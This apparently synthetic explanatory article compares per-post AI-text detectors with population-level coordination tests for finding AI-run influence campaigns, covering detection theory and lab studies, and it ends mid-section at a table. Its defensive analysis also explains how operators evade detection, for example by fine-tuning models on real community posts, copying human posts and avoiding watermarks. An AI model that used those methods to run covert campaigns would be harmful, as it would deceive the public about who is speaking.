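# Detecting coordinated AI influence: population-level statistics compared with per-post classification

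## What each approach looks for

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it. On social media, it often involves many accounts that pose as unconnected members of the public. Researchers built most of their tools for finding such accounts around campaigns that reused the same link, hashtag or block of text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write a different version of the message for every account at almost no cost. Defenders can either check each post individually for signs that a machine wrote it, or compare accounts to find patterns that unconnected people would rarely produce.

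In an invented example, forty accounts on a social network praise a city's plan to charge drivers for entering the centre. The posts all appear over one weekend, and no two share a sentence. The accounts supposedly belong to different kinds of people, including a nurse who will finally get to work on time, a shopkeeper, and a grandfather with asthma.

A per-post detector scores one text for how likely it is to be machine-written. Here its only input is the nurse's thirty words. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) describes several ways to compute the score. Some tools run the text through a language model and measure how predictable each word was. DetectGPT makes small changes to the text and measures how much the model's probability for the text changes. Other tools are classifiers trained on samples of machine text. Suppose the nurse's post scores 0.55 on a scale from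 0 to 1, and the other thirty-nine score between 0.3 and 0.7. Many real people's posts also score in that range, so a moderator who acts only on scores above 0.9 to avoid flagging them would not act on any of the forty.

Population-level detection means statistical tests on groups of accounts or whole communities. An analyst who lines up the same forty accounts might notice that thirty-four of them date from the same fortnight, that their posts arrive at even intervals through the night, and that nearly all give the same four reasons in the same order. No single post contains any of this. The tests draw on four kinds of signal:

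- Links between accounts: the analyst builds a coordination network, a graph that links accounts whose behaviour is more alike than chance would explain.
- Timing: accounts that repeatedly post the same thing within minutes of each other probably share an operator or a schedule.
- Shared style: one model working from one set of instructions may leave stylistic homogeneity, which is unusually little variation in how a set of accounts writes.
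- Argument skill: a batch of newcomers who all argue unusually well may shift a community's rhetorical-skill distribution, the spread of argument quality and persuasive techniques across its comments.

The links can rest on shared web addresses, hashtags, or semantic similarity, which is how close two texts are in meaning. Software measures this by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Timing can also be a very clear signal. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the AI company Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had used Anthropic's model Claude to write for them. On one day in September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

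### Why neither property proves deception

Platforms remove what they call coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which means accounts acting together while misleading others about who they are or about their independence. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) describes groups of accounts and pages that work together to mislead people about who they are and what they are doing, and says the company acts on this behaviour, not on what the accounts say. The current wording, in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, requires a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at its centre. An influence operation need not fit that description. For example, Anthropic counts a Russian-directed effort in the Central African Republic as an influence operation, although its main outlet was an FM radio station and a search for suspicious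 clusters of accounts would have had little to examine.

Machine authorship and coordination are both separate from deceit. The table gives an honest and a deceptive example of every combination.

| | Coordinated | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | Honest: members of a residents' group publish posts that a model drafted for the group, under their own names and with a note about it. Deceptive: an advertising agency fills 70 fake news sites with model-written articles and promotes them through fake accounts. | Honest: someone writing in a second language uses a model for help and discloses it. Deceptive: one man invents a nurse and has a model write her posts. |
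| Human-written | Honest: union members all post on the same morning because the union publicly asked them to. Deceptive: staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency run fake Twitter accounts in 2016. | Honest: a commuter posts an opinion. Deceptive: a car dealer poses as a commuter and hides the financial stake. |

The examples of the second-language writer and Russia's Internet Research Agency both come from *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy paper by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues published in *Science* in January 2026. The writer's text is AI-assisted, meaning that a real person used a model to draft, translate or polish it. A perfect per-post detector would flag the writer and miss the agency entirely, while a perfect test for coordination would catch the agency but also flag the union.

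Coordination seems more telling than machine-written text. If forty accounts present themselves as strangers, evidence that they act together counts directly against their claim to be independent, whereas a high machine-text score only shows how someone produced the words. Concluding that coordinated accounts are deceptive still requires other evidence. Renée DiResta, who spent years analysing removed campaigns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, lists internet addresses, login patterns and device information, which platforms hold but outsiders cannot see. DiResta (2026) notes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that even these did not always establish who was running a network.

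### Reading the error figures

Researchers use several measures to report a detector's mistakes, and a detector that seems excellent by one measure can do terribly by another.

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of real targets it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of innocent items it flags. Suppose 100,000 accounts discuss the driving charge and 100 of them belong to a campaign. The base rate, the share of all items that are real targets, is then 0.1%. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% flags 90 of the 100 campaign accounts. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent accounts. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are real targets, is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

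Now suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 accounts belong to the campaign. The same detector catches 9,000 of them and wrongly flags 900 people, so precision is 91%. The detector is no better than before; only the base rate has changed. In general, with b for the base rate:

precision = (true-positive rate × b) / (true-positive rate × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random target above a random innocent item, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures how well the detector ranks items, and does not depend on the base rate or the cut-off the moderator later picks. The detector in the example would have an AUC of around 0.95 or higher in both versions, including the one where eleven of every twelve flagged accounts are innocent.

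The base rate also depends on what the defender is looking for. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts with suspected links to China. According to DiResta, only 200 of those accounts were posting about American AI and energy policy, the activity that drew public attention. The base rate within the farm is therefore 100% for a defender looking for bots, but 0.1% for one looking for the energy-policy operation.

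### The case for testing coordination

Schroeder and colleagues want defenders to concentrate on coordination. They worry about what they call a malicious AI swarm, which is a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Their description was partly a forecast. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. However, The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (September 2026) had described campaigns that used autonomous agents.

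Under a proposal in *Science*, platforms and regulators could require detectors that continuously scan live traffic for "statistically anomalous coordination patterns", with public audits of their performance. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the proposal, says companies now wait until a campaign has gone viral and then purge thousands of accounts at once, which he considers too slow.

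The reasoning is partly statistical, since many accounts whose activity is similar enough are not plausibly independent, however human each one looks. It is also partly political, since testing whether accounts are authentic and independent avoids ruling on which claims are true. The proposal also fits the paper's account of the harm. People take agreement among many separate voices as evidence, and the "wisdom of crowds", where pooled judgments beat those of experts, works only if the judgments are independent. A fake crowd makes this agreement misleading even when each of its posts is accurate and well written.

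According to the paper, real grassroots movements also come in sudden bursts and are hard to tell apart from a swarm. Attackers will adapt, for instance by training their agents to reproduce the statistical patterns of real mobilisation. The stated aim is therefore to make manipulation more costly and easier to discover, with no promise of stopping it. Because there will be false positives, the paper recommends that companies promptly disclose when they flag an account and have a process for correcting errors. It also warns that governments could use badly designed mandates as political weapons.

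The proposal depends on traces that Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to hide, a problem the caveats do not quite resolve. Among the abilities that make swarms dangerous, they list varied posting rhythms and fitting slang, which can defeat the synchrony detectors that caught older bots. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, write that most existing methods of detecting coordination need identical web addresses, repeated hashtags, copied text or tight timing, and that a language model removes much of that overlap by paraphrasing or translating each message. Scanning all live traffic also means working at a very low base rate, where, by the arithmetic above, false positives are the biggest problem. The proposal is best read as an argument about what to measure. It does not establish which measurement will work against a careful operator, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing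 detectors against simulated swarms to find out.

### What per-post scores are still good for

A detector score that is too weak to classify one post can still be informative about a large set of posts. Suppose a detector flags 20% of human posts and 40% of machine posts. A flag on the nurse's post alone is very weak evidence that a machine wrote it. Across all forty accounts, the detector would flag 8 posts on average if people wrote them and 16 if a machine did, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large.

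Researchers already use detectors at the population level. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) used a commercial detector, Pangram, to compare AI-generated text in American political campaigns across states, types of candidate and periods of time. It states that the results for individual documents are uncertain. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues reported in *Lost in Transformation* (2023) that even unreliable classifiers can expose a covert campaign if a large amount of artificial content spreads at the same time.

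To aggregate results, though, an analyst first has to choose which forty posts to pool. A candidate's web pages are already grouped under the candidate's name, but the members of a covert network are not, and finding them may require a test across accounts. The detector's errors also have to be reasonably independent of one another. If the forty posters are real immigrants who all rely on the same translation tool, the detector may err in the same direction on every post, and pooling would then make the wrong answer look more certain. Pangram performs best on text with complete sentences and more than 100 words, and many social media posts are shorter than that. Even a correct result would show only who or what wrote the text, which the table above separates from deceit.

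The two approaches can be used together. *When Detection Fails* (2025), a study of how well detectors work on single social media posts, recommends that real investigations combine the text with account characteristics, such as the photo and posting frequency, and with signs that groups of accounts are acting together.

### Whether the campaigns change anyone's mind

How much a missed campaign matters depends on what campaigns achieve, and the evidence of their effects is weaker than the alarm about them suggests. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) grants that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question, noting that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." Earlier campaigns give some reason to doubt that the effect is large. Six networks that Twitter removed before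 the 2022 American midterm elections had produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (about 84%) received no likes. Schroeder and colleagues similarly report that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

Better text has not obviously changed this. Anthropic found that most of the content from the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 drew little or no authentic engagement, and that content distributed by state media reached the most people. The company shut down some of those operations before they could build an audience, so the finding is weaker evidence of what they could have achieved. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues more generally that mass persuasion is hard, that target audiences are difficult to reach, and that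 commentators overstated the effect of generative AI on the 2024 elections.

Opinion change may be the wrong measure, however. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studied eleven invented stories about luxury purchases by the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy. A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 planted the stories and used paid influencers to spread them. On average, a story made up about 8% of all conversation about Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared. Linvill thinks the campaign aims to influence what people talk about, partly because politicians may mistake the talk for public opinion.

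If that is right, the damage is a distorted picture of what the public cares about, and a defender would want to know how much of a conversation is manufactured. Warren and Linvill could estimate this without judging who wrote any particular post. They counted how often a word such as "Cartier" appeared alongside Zelenskyy's name before and after the story broke. Almost nobody had used the two together beforehand. Forty differently worded posts about a driving charge contain no such distinctive word, because real supporters of the charge use the same vocabulary.

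## Theory: what one post can reveal and what many can

Two mathematical results explain much of the difference between per-post and population-level detection. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that no detector can judge single texts well if a model's writing is similar enough to human writing. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that even a tiny difference between the two can be detected with enough texts from the same source. The results are compatible because they concern different amounts of evidence.

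### The ceiling for a single post

Imagine two lotteries over all possible posts. The human lottery gives each post the probability that a person would write it, and the machine lottery gives the probability that a certain model would. Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart the lotteries are. Take any set of posts, for example all posts with more than two commas, and compare the chance that a machine post falls in the set with the chance that a human post does. TV is the largest gap that any set produces. It also equals half the sum of the gaps for individual posts:

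TV = ½ × Σ |P(machine writes the post) − P(person writes the post)|

The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine posts is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of posts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no post could come from both. The posts a detector flags form one such set, so its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. For example, if a detector flags 40% of machine posts and 20% of human posts, TV must be at least 0.2.

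Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, expresses the limit on per-post detection as an error rate. When human and machine posts are equally common, the best possible detector is wrong ½ × (1 − TV) of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of posts. At a TV of 0.1, the error rate is 45%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A better algorithm can approach this error rate but cannot go below it, because a post that either source could have written does not contain enough information to identify its source.

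Sadasivan and colleagues turn the same fact into a limit on AUC. Besides being a chance of correct ranking, AUC is the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the moderator moves the cut-off. A useless detector traces the diagonal, which has an area of ½ beneath it. The best conceivable curve is the diagonal raised by TV, which adds an area of TV. But no rate can exceed 1, and this cuts a triangle with two sides of length TV off the top. Hence:

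AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. For a TV of 0.5, it is 0.875. A moderator who can tolerate few false positives faces a stricter limit. With a TV of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 11% of machine posts. Catching 90% at that false-positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89, so the distributions of human and machine posts must barely overlap.

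Sadasivan and colleagues show that for any distribution of human text, there is some distribution of machine text for which a detector reaches the upper limit on AUC. For other pairs of distributions, even the best detector falls short of that limit. At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1, its AUC can be as low as 0.55.

In another respect, the calculation is too generous, because it assumes that the detector knows the exact distributions of human and machine text. A nurse, a lawyer and someone writing in a second language each have a different distribution, and a moderator rarely knows which one applies. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, works out the consequence for universities, though the mathematics is the same for a social network. Suppose 10% of writers have a style within a TV of 0.05 of the model's. A detector that catches 80% of machine text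 must then flag at least 75% of what those writers produce, which puts the false-positive rate for the whole population at 7.5% or more. If the university insists that no individual face a false-positive rate above 1%, and the closest writer is also at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine text. Garland chose these inputs for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. The example still shows that a detector can fail some people badly even if models never improve.

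### Why many posts are easier than one

Chakraborty and colleagues use the example of a Twitter account that is either a bot or a person. An analyst can read hundreds of its posts, so the relevant limit is the one for many posts rather than one.

Their proof counts how many posts fall in the set whose total probability differs most between the human and machine distributions. If 45% of human posts and 55% of machine posts fall in this set, TV is 0.1, and a single post is weak evidence of who wrote it. Out of 600 posts, however, about 270 should fall in the set if a person wrote them and about 330 if a machine did. An analyst who sets the cut-off at 300 will mistake human posts for machine posts, or the reverse, less than 1% of the time. The general upper bound on the probability of each mistake is looser, at e^(−n × TV²/2) for n posts, or 5% here.

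The number of posts needed to reach a target AUC, written A, therefore grows roughly as:

n ≈ (1/TV²) × ln(1/(1 − A))

Halving the distance quadruples the number of posts needed. Chakraborty and colleagues present this number as a minimum, but their proof shows that a number of this order is enough. They also wrongly assume that the best detector always reaches the AUC ceiling, but correcting this changes only the constant in front of the formula.

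The number of posts an analyst needs depends on Hellinger divergence, as Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) note in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*. This measure is related to TV and sums the squared differences between the square roots of the two probabilities. Two models with the same TV can differ a lot on this measure, so one can take far fewer posts to detect than the other. Suppose a model puts a phrase that no person would ever write into 10% of its posts and is otherwise indistinguishable from people. Its TV is 0.1, and 22 posts give a 90% chance of seeing the phrase at least once. The 45% and 55% split above, a slight tilt in every post, also has a TV of 0.1, but bringing both error rates down to 10% takes about 160 posts.

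Chakraborty and colleagues also tried pooling on real text. Giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. If scores follow a bell curve, a second independent passage should raise the AUC to only about 0.81, so the way they rebuilt the training data probably also contributed to the gain.

The sample-size result assumes that all the posts come from one source, that they are independent, and that the detector knows the probability distributions of both human and AI text. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document are usually correlated, that a teacher cannot ask a student for dozens of essays, and that a person may write some of a bot's tweets.

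I think the correlation objection is the most serious one for covert campaigns.

If the detector's scores on any two posts have a correlation of 0.1, forty posts carry about as much information as eight independent ones, and no number of posts can carry more than ten independent ones would. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent text, but they assume that the text divides into independent blocks, such as topics. This doesn't cover forty accounts that all run on one set of instructions, because their posts don't divide into independent blocks.

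A pool of posts is also weaker evidence when it includes human material. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, study machine text in which a share α of the sentences looks exactly like human writing. The number of sentences needed for detection grows as 1/((1 − α)² × TV²). The same arithmetic applies to an account that copies some of its posts from real people. If it copies half of them, the analyst needs four times as many posts, and if it copies 90%, a hundred times as many.

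### Length inside one post

Evidence also builds up within a post, word by word. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, analyse detectors that give each token (a word or part of a word) a value and average the values. An average over few tokens is noisy, and its spread shrinks with the square root of the length. They derive the minimum length, in tokens, at which such a detector reaches a chosen true-positive rate:

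n* = (1/ρ) × ((z₁ × σ₀ + z₂ × σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))²

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the average token values for human and machine text, and σ₀ and σ₁ are their standard deviations. z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and grow as the permitted rates of false positives and misses shrink. ρ, which is at most 1, adjusts for overlapping information in neighbouring tokens. In the paper's simulated example, the averages differ by 0.25, both standard deviations are 1, and ρ is about 0.54. A false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 80% then require 298 tokens. Halving the difference between the averages would quadruple the number of tokens required.

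By the fitted formula, a real detector that averages how probable each token is under a language model needs about 1,100 tokens to reach an 80% true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate. The nurse's thirty words come to perhaps 40 tokens. The 1,100 figure is an extrapolation, since Janga and Zhan tested nothing longer than 200 tokens.

Short posts create a further problem if a platform sets its cut-off on long ones. Their scores are noisier, so more human posts cross the cut-off. If the average human score is the same at every length, a cut-off with a 1% false-positive rate at one length has a rate of 5.0% at half that length and 12.2% at a quarter of it. The average was the same at every length for Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two models. With a cut-off meant to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens, it flagged 29.4% of human texts with 10 tokens. For the token-probability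 detector, the average human score falls in short texts, and the same procedure flagged only 1.0% of 10-token human texts but missed more machine text.

Janga and Zhan propose setting a separate score cut-off for each range of post lengths and giving no verdict where the detector is too weak. For each range, they estimate the share of machine text that the detector catches. If even the upper end of the estimate is below a chosen minimum, they label every post in that range "insufficient evidence", whatever its score. With the minimum at 80%, all three of their detectors returned "insufficient evidence" at every length they tested.

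A post too short to classify on its own can still add evidence to a pool, but short posts add less evidence per token than long ones. When each passage counts as one unit in the formula, the fitted scores imply that the token-probability detector needs about six independent passages of 200 tokens (1,200 tokens in total) to reach 80%, or about 600 passages of 10 tokens (6,000 in total). The difference is probably because a language model predicts poorly until it has seen some context.

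### Finding the posts that belong together

Pooling works only if an analyst has the right group of posts. An operator can make that group hard to find by spreading 600 posts over forty accounts, so that each account writes only fifteen. There are about 10^152 ways to choose forty accounts from 100,000, too many for any computer to check.

The usual alternative is to compare accounts two at a time. Among 100,000 accounts there are 100,000 × 99,999 / 2 pairs, or about 5 billion. A test that wrongly links one innocent pair in a million would still produce about 5,000 false links. A campaign of 100 accounts contains 4,950 pairs, so even if the test found every one of them, about half of all links would be false. The false links would be scattered across roughly 9,500 innocent accounts, so a platform that suspended every linked account would remove about 95 innocent users for each campaign account.

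Statisticians have standard corrections for this, two of which *Meta-validation of bipartite network projections* (2021) applies to networks. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false link at 5%, each pair's test would need an error rate of one in 100 billion. The false discovery rate method is less strict and limits the expected share of accepted links that are false. Both corrections discard weak but genuine links, and very small error rates are hard to compute. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) compare each pair with 100,000 random draws, which is too few to establish a probability below about one in 100,000 for any one type of behaviour. They apply no correction and use the results to rank accounts.

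Looking for clusters helps more because, unlike chance links, a campaign's links are bunched together. If the errors were independent, the expected number of trios of innocent accounts with all three pairs falsely linked would be about 0.0002. But errors on real platforms are not independent, since three or even three thousand fans of the same football club may share URLs, hashtags and posting times for the same innocent reason.

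Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, calculate how strong the signal must be for a hidden group to be detectable at all. They give every pair a score that averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when accounts act independently. A coordinated group then forms a block of raised scores inside a huge table of noise. The signal strength is the average score of the pairs in that block. Putting 100,000 accounts into their formulas gives these approximate thresholds:

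| Size of the group | No test is reliable below | Checking every possible group works above | Adding up all scores works above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 accounts | 0.63 | 0.90 | 91 |
| 100 accounts | 0.37 | 0.53 | 14 |
| 1,000 accounts | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Below the lowest threshold, the false-alarm and miss probabilities of any test add up to at least 0.34. For small groups, there is a wide range of signal strengths at which a campaign is detectable in principle, but only by an exhaustive search that no computer could finish. Other practical methods can do better than adding up all the scores, though they too need a stronger signal than the exhaustive search. A thousand coordinated accounts can be detected from a much fainter resemblance than forty can. Detecting that a group exists is also easier than identifying its members, which the sum of all scores cannot do.

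Combining different kinds of behaviour lowers every threshold. M independent signals of equal strength lower the thresholds by a factor of √M, so four signals halve them. But real signals overlap, since one post can contain both a link and a hashtag. The formulas also treat the scores of different pairs as independent, and the football fans' scores are not. That dependence may partly explain why Iannucci and colleagues could extract unusually dense groups from nearly every type of behaviour they examined, whether or not those groups matched the real operation.

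### Rare campaigns and honest AI users

Now suppose a platform skips the grouping and scores every post. Out of a million posts, 10,000 come from a campaign. A detector with the same 90% true-positive rate and 1% false-positive rate as in the driving-charge example flags 9,000 campaign posts and 9,900 others, so its precision is 48%.

That calculation assumes that every honest post is human-written. If honest users had a model write 10% of theirs, there would be 99,000 honest AI-written posts. A perfect AI-text detector would flag all of these along with the campaign's 10,000, so only 9% of the flagged posts would come from the campaign. With the imperfect detector, the share would be about 8%. Nearly all the remaining error comes from using AI authorship as a stand-in for deception, so improving the detector hardly helps. A perfect detector would reach 50% precision only if honest users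 wrote no more than about 1% of their posts with AI.

Coordination tests have a similar ceiling on precision. If a campaign controls 100 of 100,000 accounts, and 1% of the honest accounts belong to fan clubs, unions or other open groups that post together, a perfect coordination detector also has a precision of about 9%. Which method has the higher ceiling depends on whether honest users more often write with AI or post in coordination, and that varies between platforms and over time. As more people use AI to write, the ceiling for AI-text detection falls, but the ceiling for coordination tests need not change.

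### What the mathematics leaves open

None of these formulas determines how large TV is for current models, or whether it shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues offer some evidence that it shrinks. They sorted all tokens into five categories and compared the resulting sequences for human web text and for four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The estimated TV was smaller for larger models. But this sorting discards most of the information, so the estimates can only understate the true TV, and a fall in them does not prove that the true TV fell.

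GPT-2 also learned only to imitate text, whereas developers train today's chatbots further to be helpful and clear. That training can make a model write less like people on social media even as it becomes more capable. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly note that a model that improves people's writing may have a better and therefore different distribution. An operator can counter this by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on chosen examples, such as real posts from the target community. An exact match is unlikely because people vary so much, and any remaining gap is detectable in principle. But at a TV of 0.01, the counting test above would need 60,000 posts instead of 600, more than a small campaign would ever write.

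It is also unclear whether an operator can make accounts statistically independent and still push one message. Suppose the forty fake supporters of the driving charge post as if they had been chosen at random from the real supporters, with the same spread of reasons, styles and hours. Their posts would then be indistinguishable from those of forty real supporters, however many were pooled. Reacting to news can also hide coordination. One of the baselines that Iannucci and colleagues use treats a burst of activity around a viral item as normal, so accounts that only join such bursts show little excess coordination.

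Such a campaign would still increase the number of supportive posts. If real supporters write about 1,600 posts in a weekend, the total typically varies by about 40 through chance, so 40 extra posts would not stand out. An extra 400 would, but a newspaper story about the charge could cause the same rise, and the total would not show which accounts were fake.

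## Laboratory tests of per-post detectors

Two laboratory studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about how easily a detector can classify a single text. *When Detection Fails*, published in June 2025, found that a commercial detector did no better than chance on tweets from a model the researchers had fine-tuned. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, published seventeen months later by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), reported two detectors that caught 97% of fully machine-written documents and wrongly flagged at most one human document in nearly ten thousand. The studies used different texts, generators and kinds of detector, and differences in how the detectors work explain much of the gap.

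### Word-probability scores

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. Chatbots mostly pick probable words, and people pick improbable ones more often, so predictable text can be a sign of machine writing. The average probability is a poor guide by itself because some passages are predictable whoever writes them. For example, almost anyone who has written "Happy New" will write "Year" next.

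Fast-DetectGPT corrects for this by comparing each word with the words the model would have picked at the same point. Suppose the nurse writes "I'll finally get to work on", and the model gives "time" a probability of 80%, "foot" 10% and "Monday" 10%. A word drawn in those proportions has an average log-probability of −0.64. The log-probability of "time" is −0.22, which is 0.42 above that average, while "foot" would be 1.66 below it. The detector adds up these differences over the whole text and divides by the amount such a sum usually varies:

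score = (log-probability of the text − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when the model draws each word itself. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) reports average scores of 4.56 for 100 machine-written documents and −0.24 for 100 human-written ones.

Binoculars uses two closely related language models. It measures how improbable the text's words are under the first model and divides that by how improbable the first model's predictions are under the second. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. A post asking the city to exempt antique hearses from the driving charge contains improbable words whoever wrote it, but the unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes little.

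Neither method needs labelled examples, except to set a cut-off. Both usually have to use a stand-in model, because the defender seldom has access to the model that wrote the text. The scores are therefore informative only if the two models assign high probability to similar words.

### Trained classifiers

To train a classifier, developers collect texts that they know to be human or machine-written, then adjust a neural network until the scores it gives those texts match the labels as closely as possible. The developers of Pangram, a classifier of this type, explained in 2024 that they pair human texts with machine texts on the same subject and of similar length, so that the network cannot tell them apart by subject. They also search large collections of human writing for texts that the classifier wrongly flags, and retrain it on those.

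A classifier risks learning incidental differences between the human and AI texts it was trained on. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of a text, such as its punctuation and the variety of its vocabulary. Their F1 scores, which combine precision with the true-positive rate and have a maximum of 1, were 0.97 on one benchmark and 0.80 on another. The classifiers did much worse on kinds of text or generators that were not in their training data. The features that mattered most also differed between the benchmarks. One benchmark contains a lot of fiction and the other draws on sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, so part of the classifiers' apparent skill at recognising AI text was familiarity with a particular collection.

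### Asking a frontier model

The simplest method is to give the text to one of the most capable current models and ask who wrote it. Desai and colleagues gave each model one document, with no web access, tools or samples for comparison. They asked it to list the main evidence, with quotations, and then estimate the share of the prose and the share of the ideas that AI produced, each as a number between 0 and 1. They counted 0.5 or more as a verdict of AI.

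The wording of the question matters, at least for ideas. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly attributed human ideas to AI 22.9% of the time when given a bare question, and 2.2% of the time when given the full prompt. For prose, the false-positive rate stayed between 3% and 4% regardless of the prompt.

The method is also fairly cheap. At list prices, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. But a platform would still hesitate to run either on every post.

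### Watermarks

Unlike the other methods, watermarking requires the provider to mark the text while the model is writing it. In a common design, the provider's software uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into two halves, with a new split at every position. It then makes the words in one half, called green words, slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can repeat the splits and count the green words.

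In a post of 40 tokens, a person who doesn't know the key will use about 20 green ones. If the watermark raises the green share to 70%, a machine's post will have about 28. A person would reach 28 or more by chance in roughly one post in 120, which is too often for a platform that checks millions of posts. In a post of 200 tokens, the machine would use about 140 green ones, and a person would match that less than once in 100 million posts. The counts can also be added across posts, so forty short posts from one watermarked model would be easy to recognise together.

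A watermark detector's false-positive rate can be calculated from the key without a sample of human writing, which is an advantage over the other three methods. However, watermarks work only if the provider cooperates, and someone who runs an openly released model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. Pudasaini and colleagues also note that paraphrasing weakens the watermark. A provider that fine-tunes and hosts a model for a customer still controls the model's word selection, so it could watermark even text that closely imitates tweets. Neither of the two studies tested this.

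### Tweets from a fine-tuned model

In *When Detection Fails*, Hillary Dawkins and two colleagues at the National Research Council Canada tried to reproduce what a moderately skilled campaign would do. They took 11,000 tweets that people wrote before March 2022, when chatbots were still rare, with 1,000 on each of eleven contested topics such as abortion, Brexit and climate change. They then generated 505,159 tweets on the same topics with two OpenAI models and two of Meta's Llama models, in standard and fine-tuned versions. For some, the model paraphrased or varied a real tweet. For others, it received only a topic and a position to take, which is closer to how a campaign would work.

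The table shows how accurately each detector told tweets of this last type, generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, from human tweets. Half of the tweets in each detector's test were human, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Judge | Standard GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same model's tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
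| Binoculars with its usual cut-off | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The human readers were 250 people recruited online. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.495 on the fine-tuned model's tweets, close to the 0.5 expected from chance, so no other cut-off would have made it useful.

A comparison of the tweets' language suggests that the successful detectors had been picking up differences in style that fine-tuning mostly removed. Standard GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do, with more contractions and far more emojis. On a scale where 1 means that every machine tweet had more emojis than every human one, the difference was 0.92. After fine-tuning it was 0.05, and the differences in length and contractions had nearly vanished too. The fine-tuned model still used somewhat fewer hashtags and capital letters than people.

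The 71.6% accuracy in the first row of the table also gives a value that the theory alone does not. By the limit on per-post accuracy given earlier, the total variation distance between the fine-tuned model's tweets and the human ones was at least 0.43, which is large. If a classifier with this accuracy made both kinds of error equally often, a majority vote of its judgments on forty independent posts from one source would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

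This classifier was trained on the campaign model's own output, which a real operator would keep private. The researchers therefore also tested classifiers trained on other models' output. A classifier trained on tweets from standard GPT-4o was 50.5% accurate on tweets from the fine-tuned version, which is too low to be useful. Accuracy was 67.0% when the training tweets came from a fine-tuned Llama model and 69.4% when they came from a sister version of the fine-tuned GPT-4o. The paper concludes that detection is not feasible while the exact model stays private. That seems right for a single tweet, but 67% accuracy is useful for a pool of tweets, and a defender could get it by building an imitation of the attacker's model.

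That figure is probably optimistic, because all the fine-tuned models learned from the same collection of tweets and received the same kind of instructions, and a real defender would have to guess both. Some of the accuracy may also come from quirks in how the researchers collected the human tweets, a problem Pudasaini and colleagues found in other benchmarks.

### Long documents and the newest detectors

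Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including student essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and web pages. The average length across their collection was about 750 words. The results for the two leading detectors and two other frontier models were:

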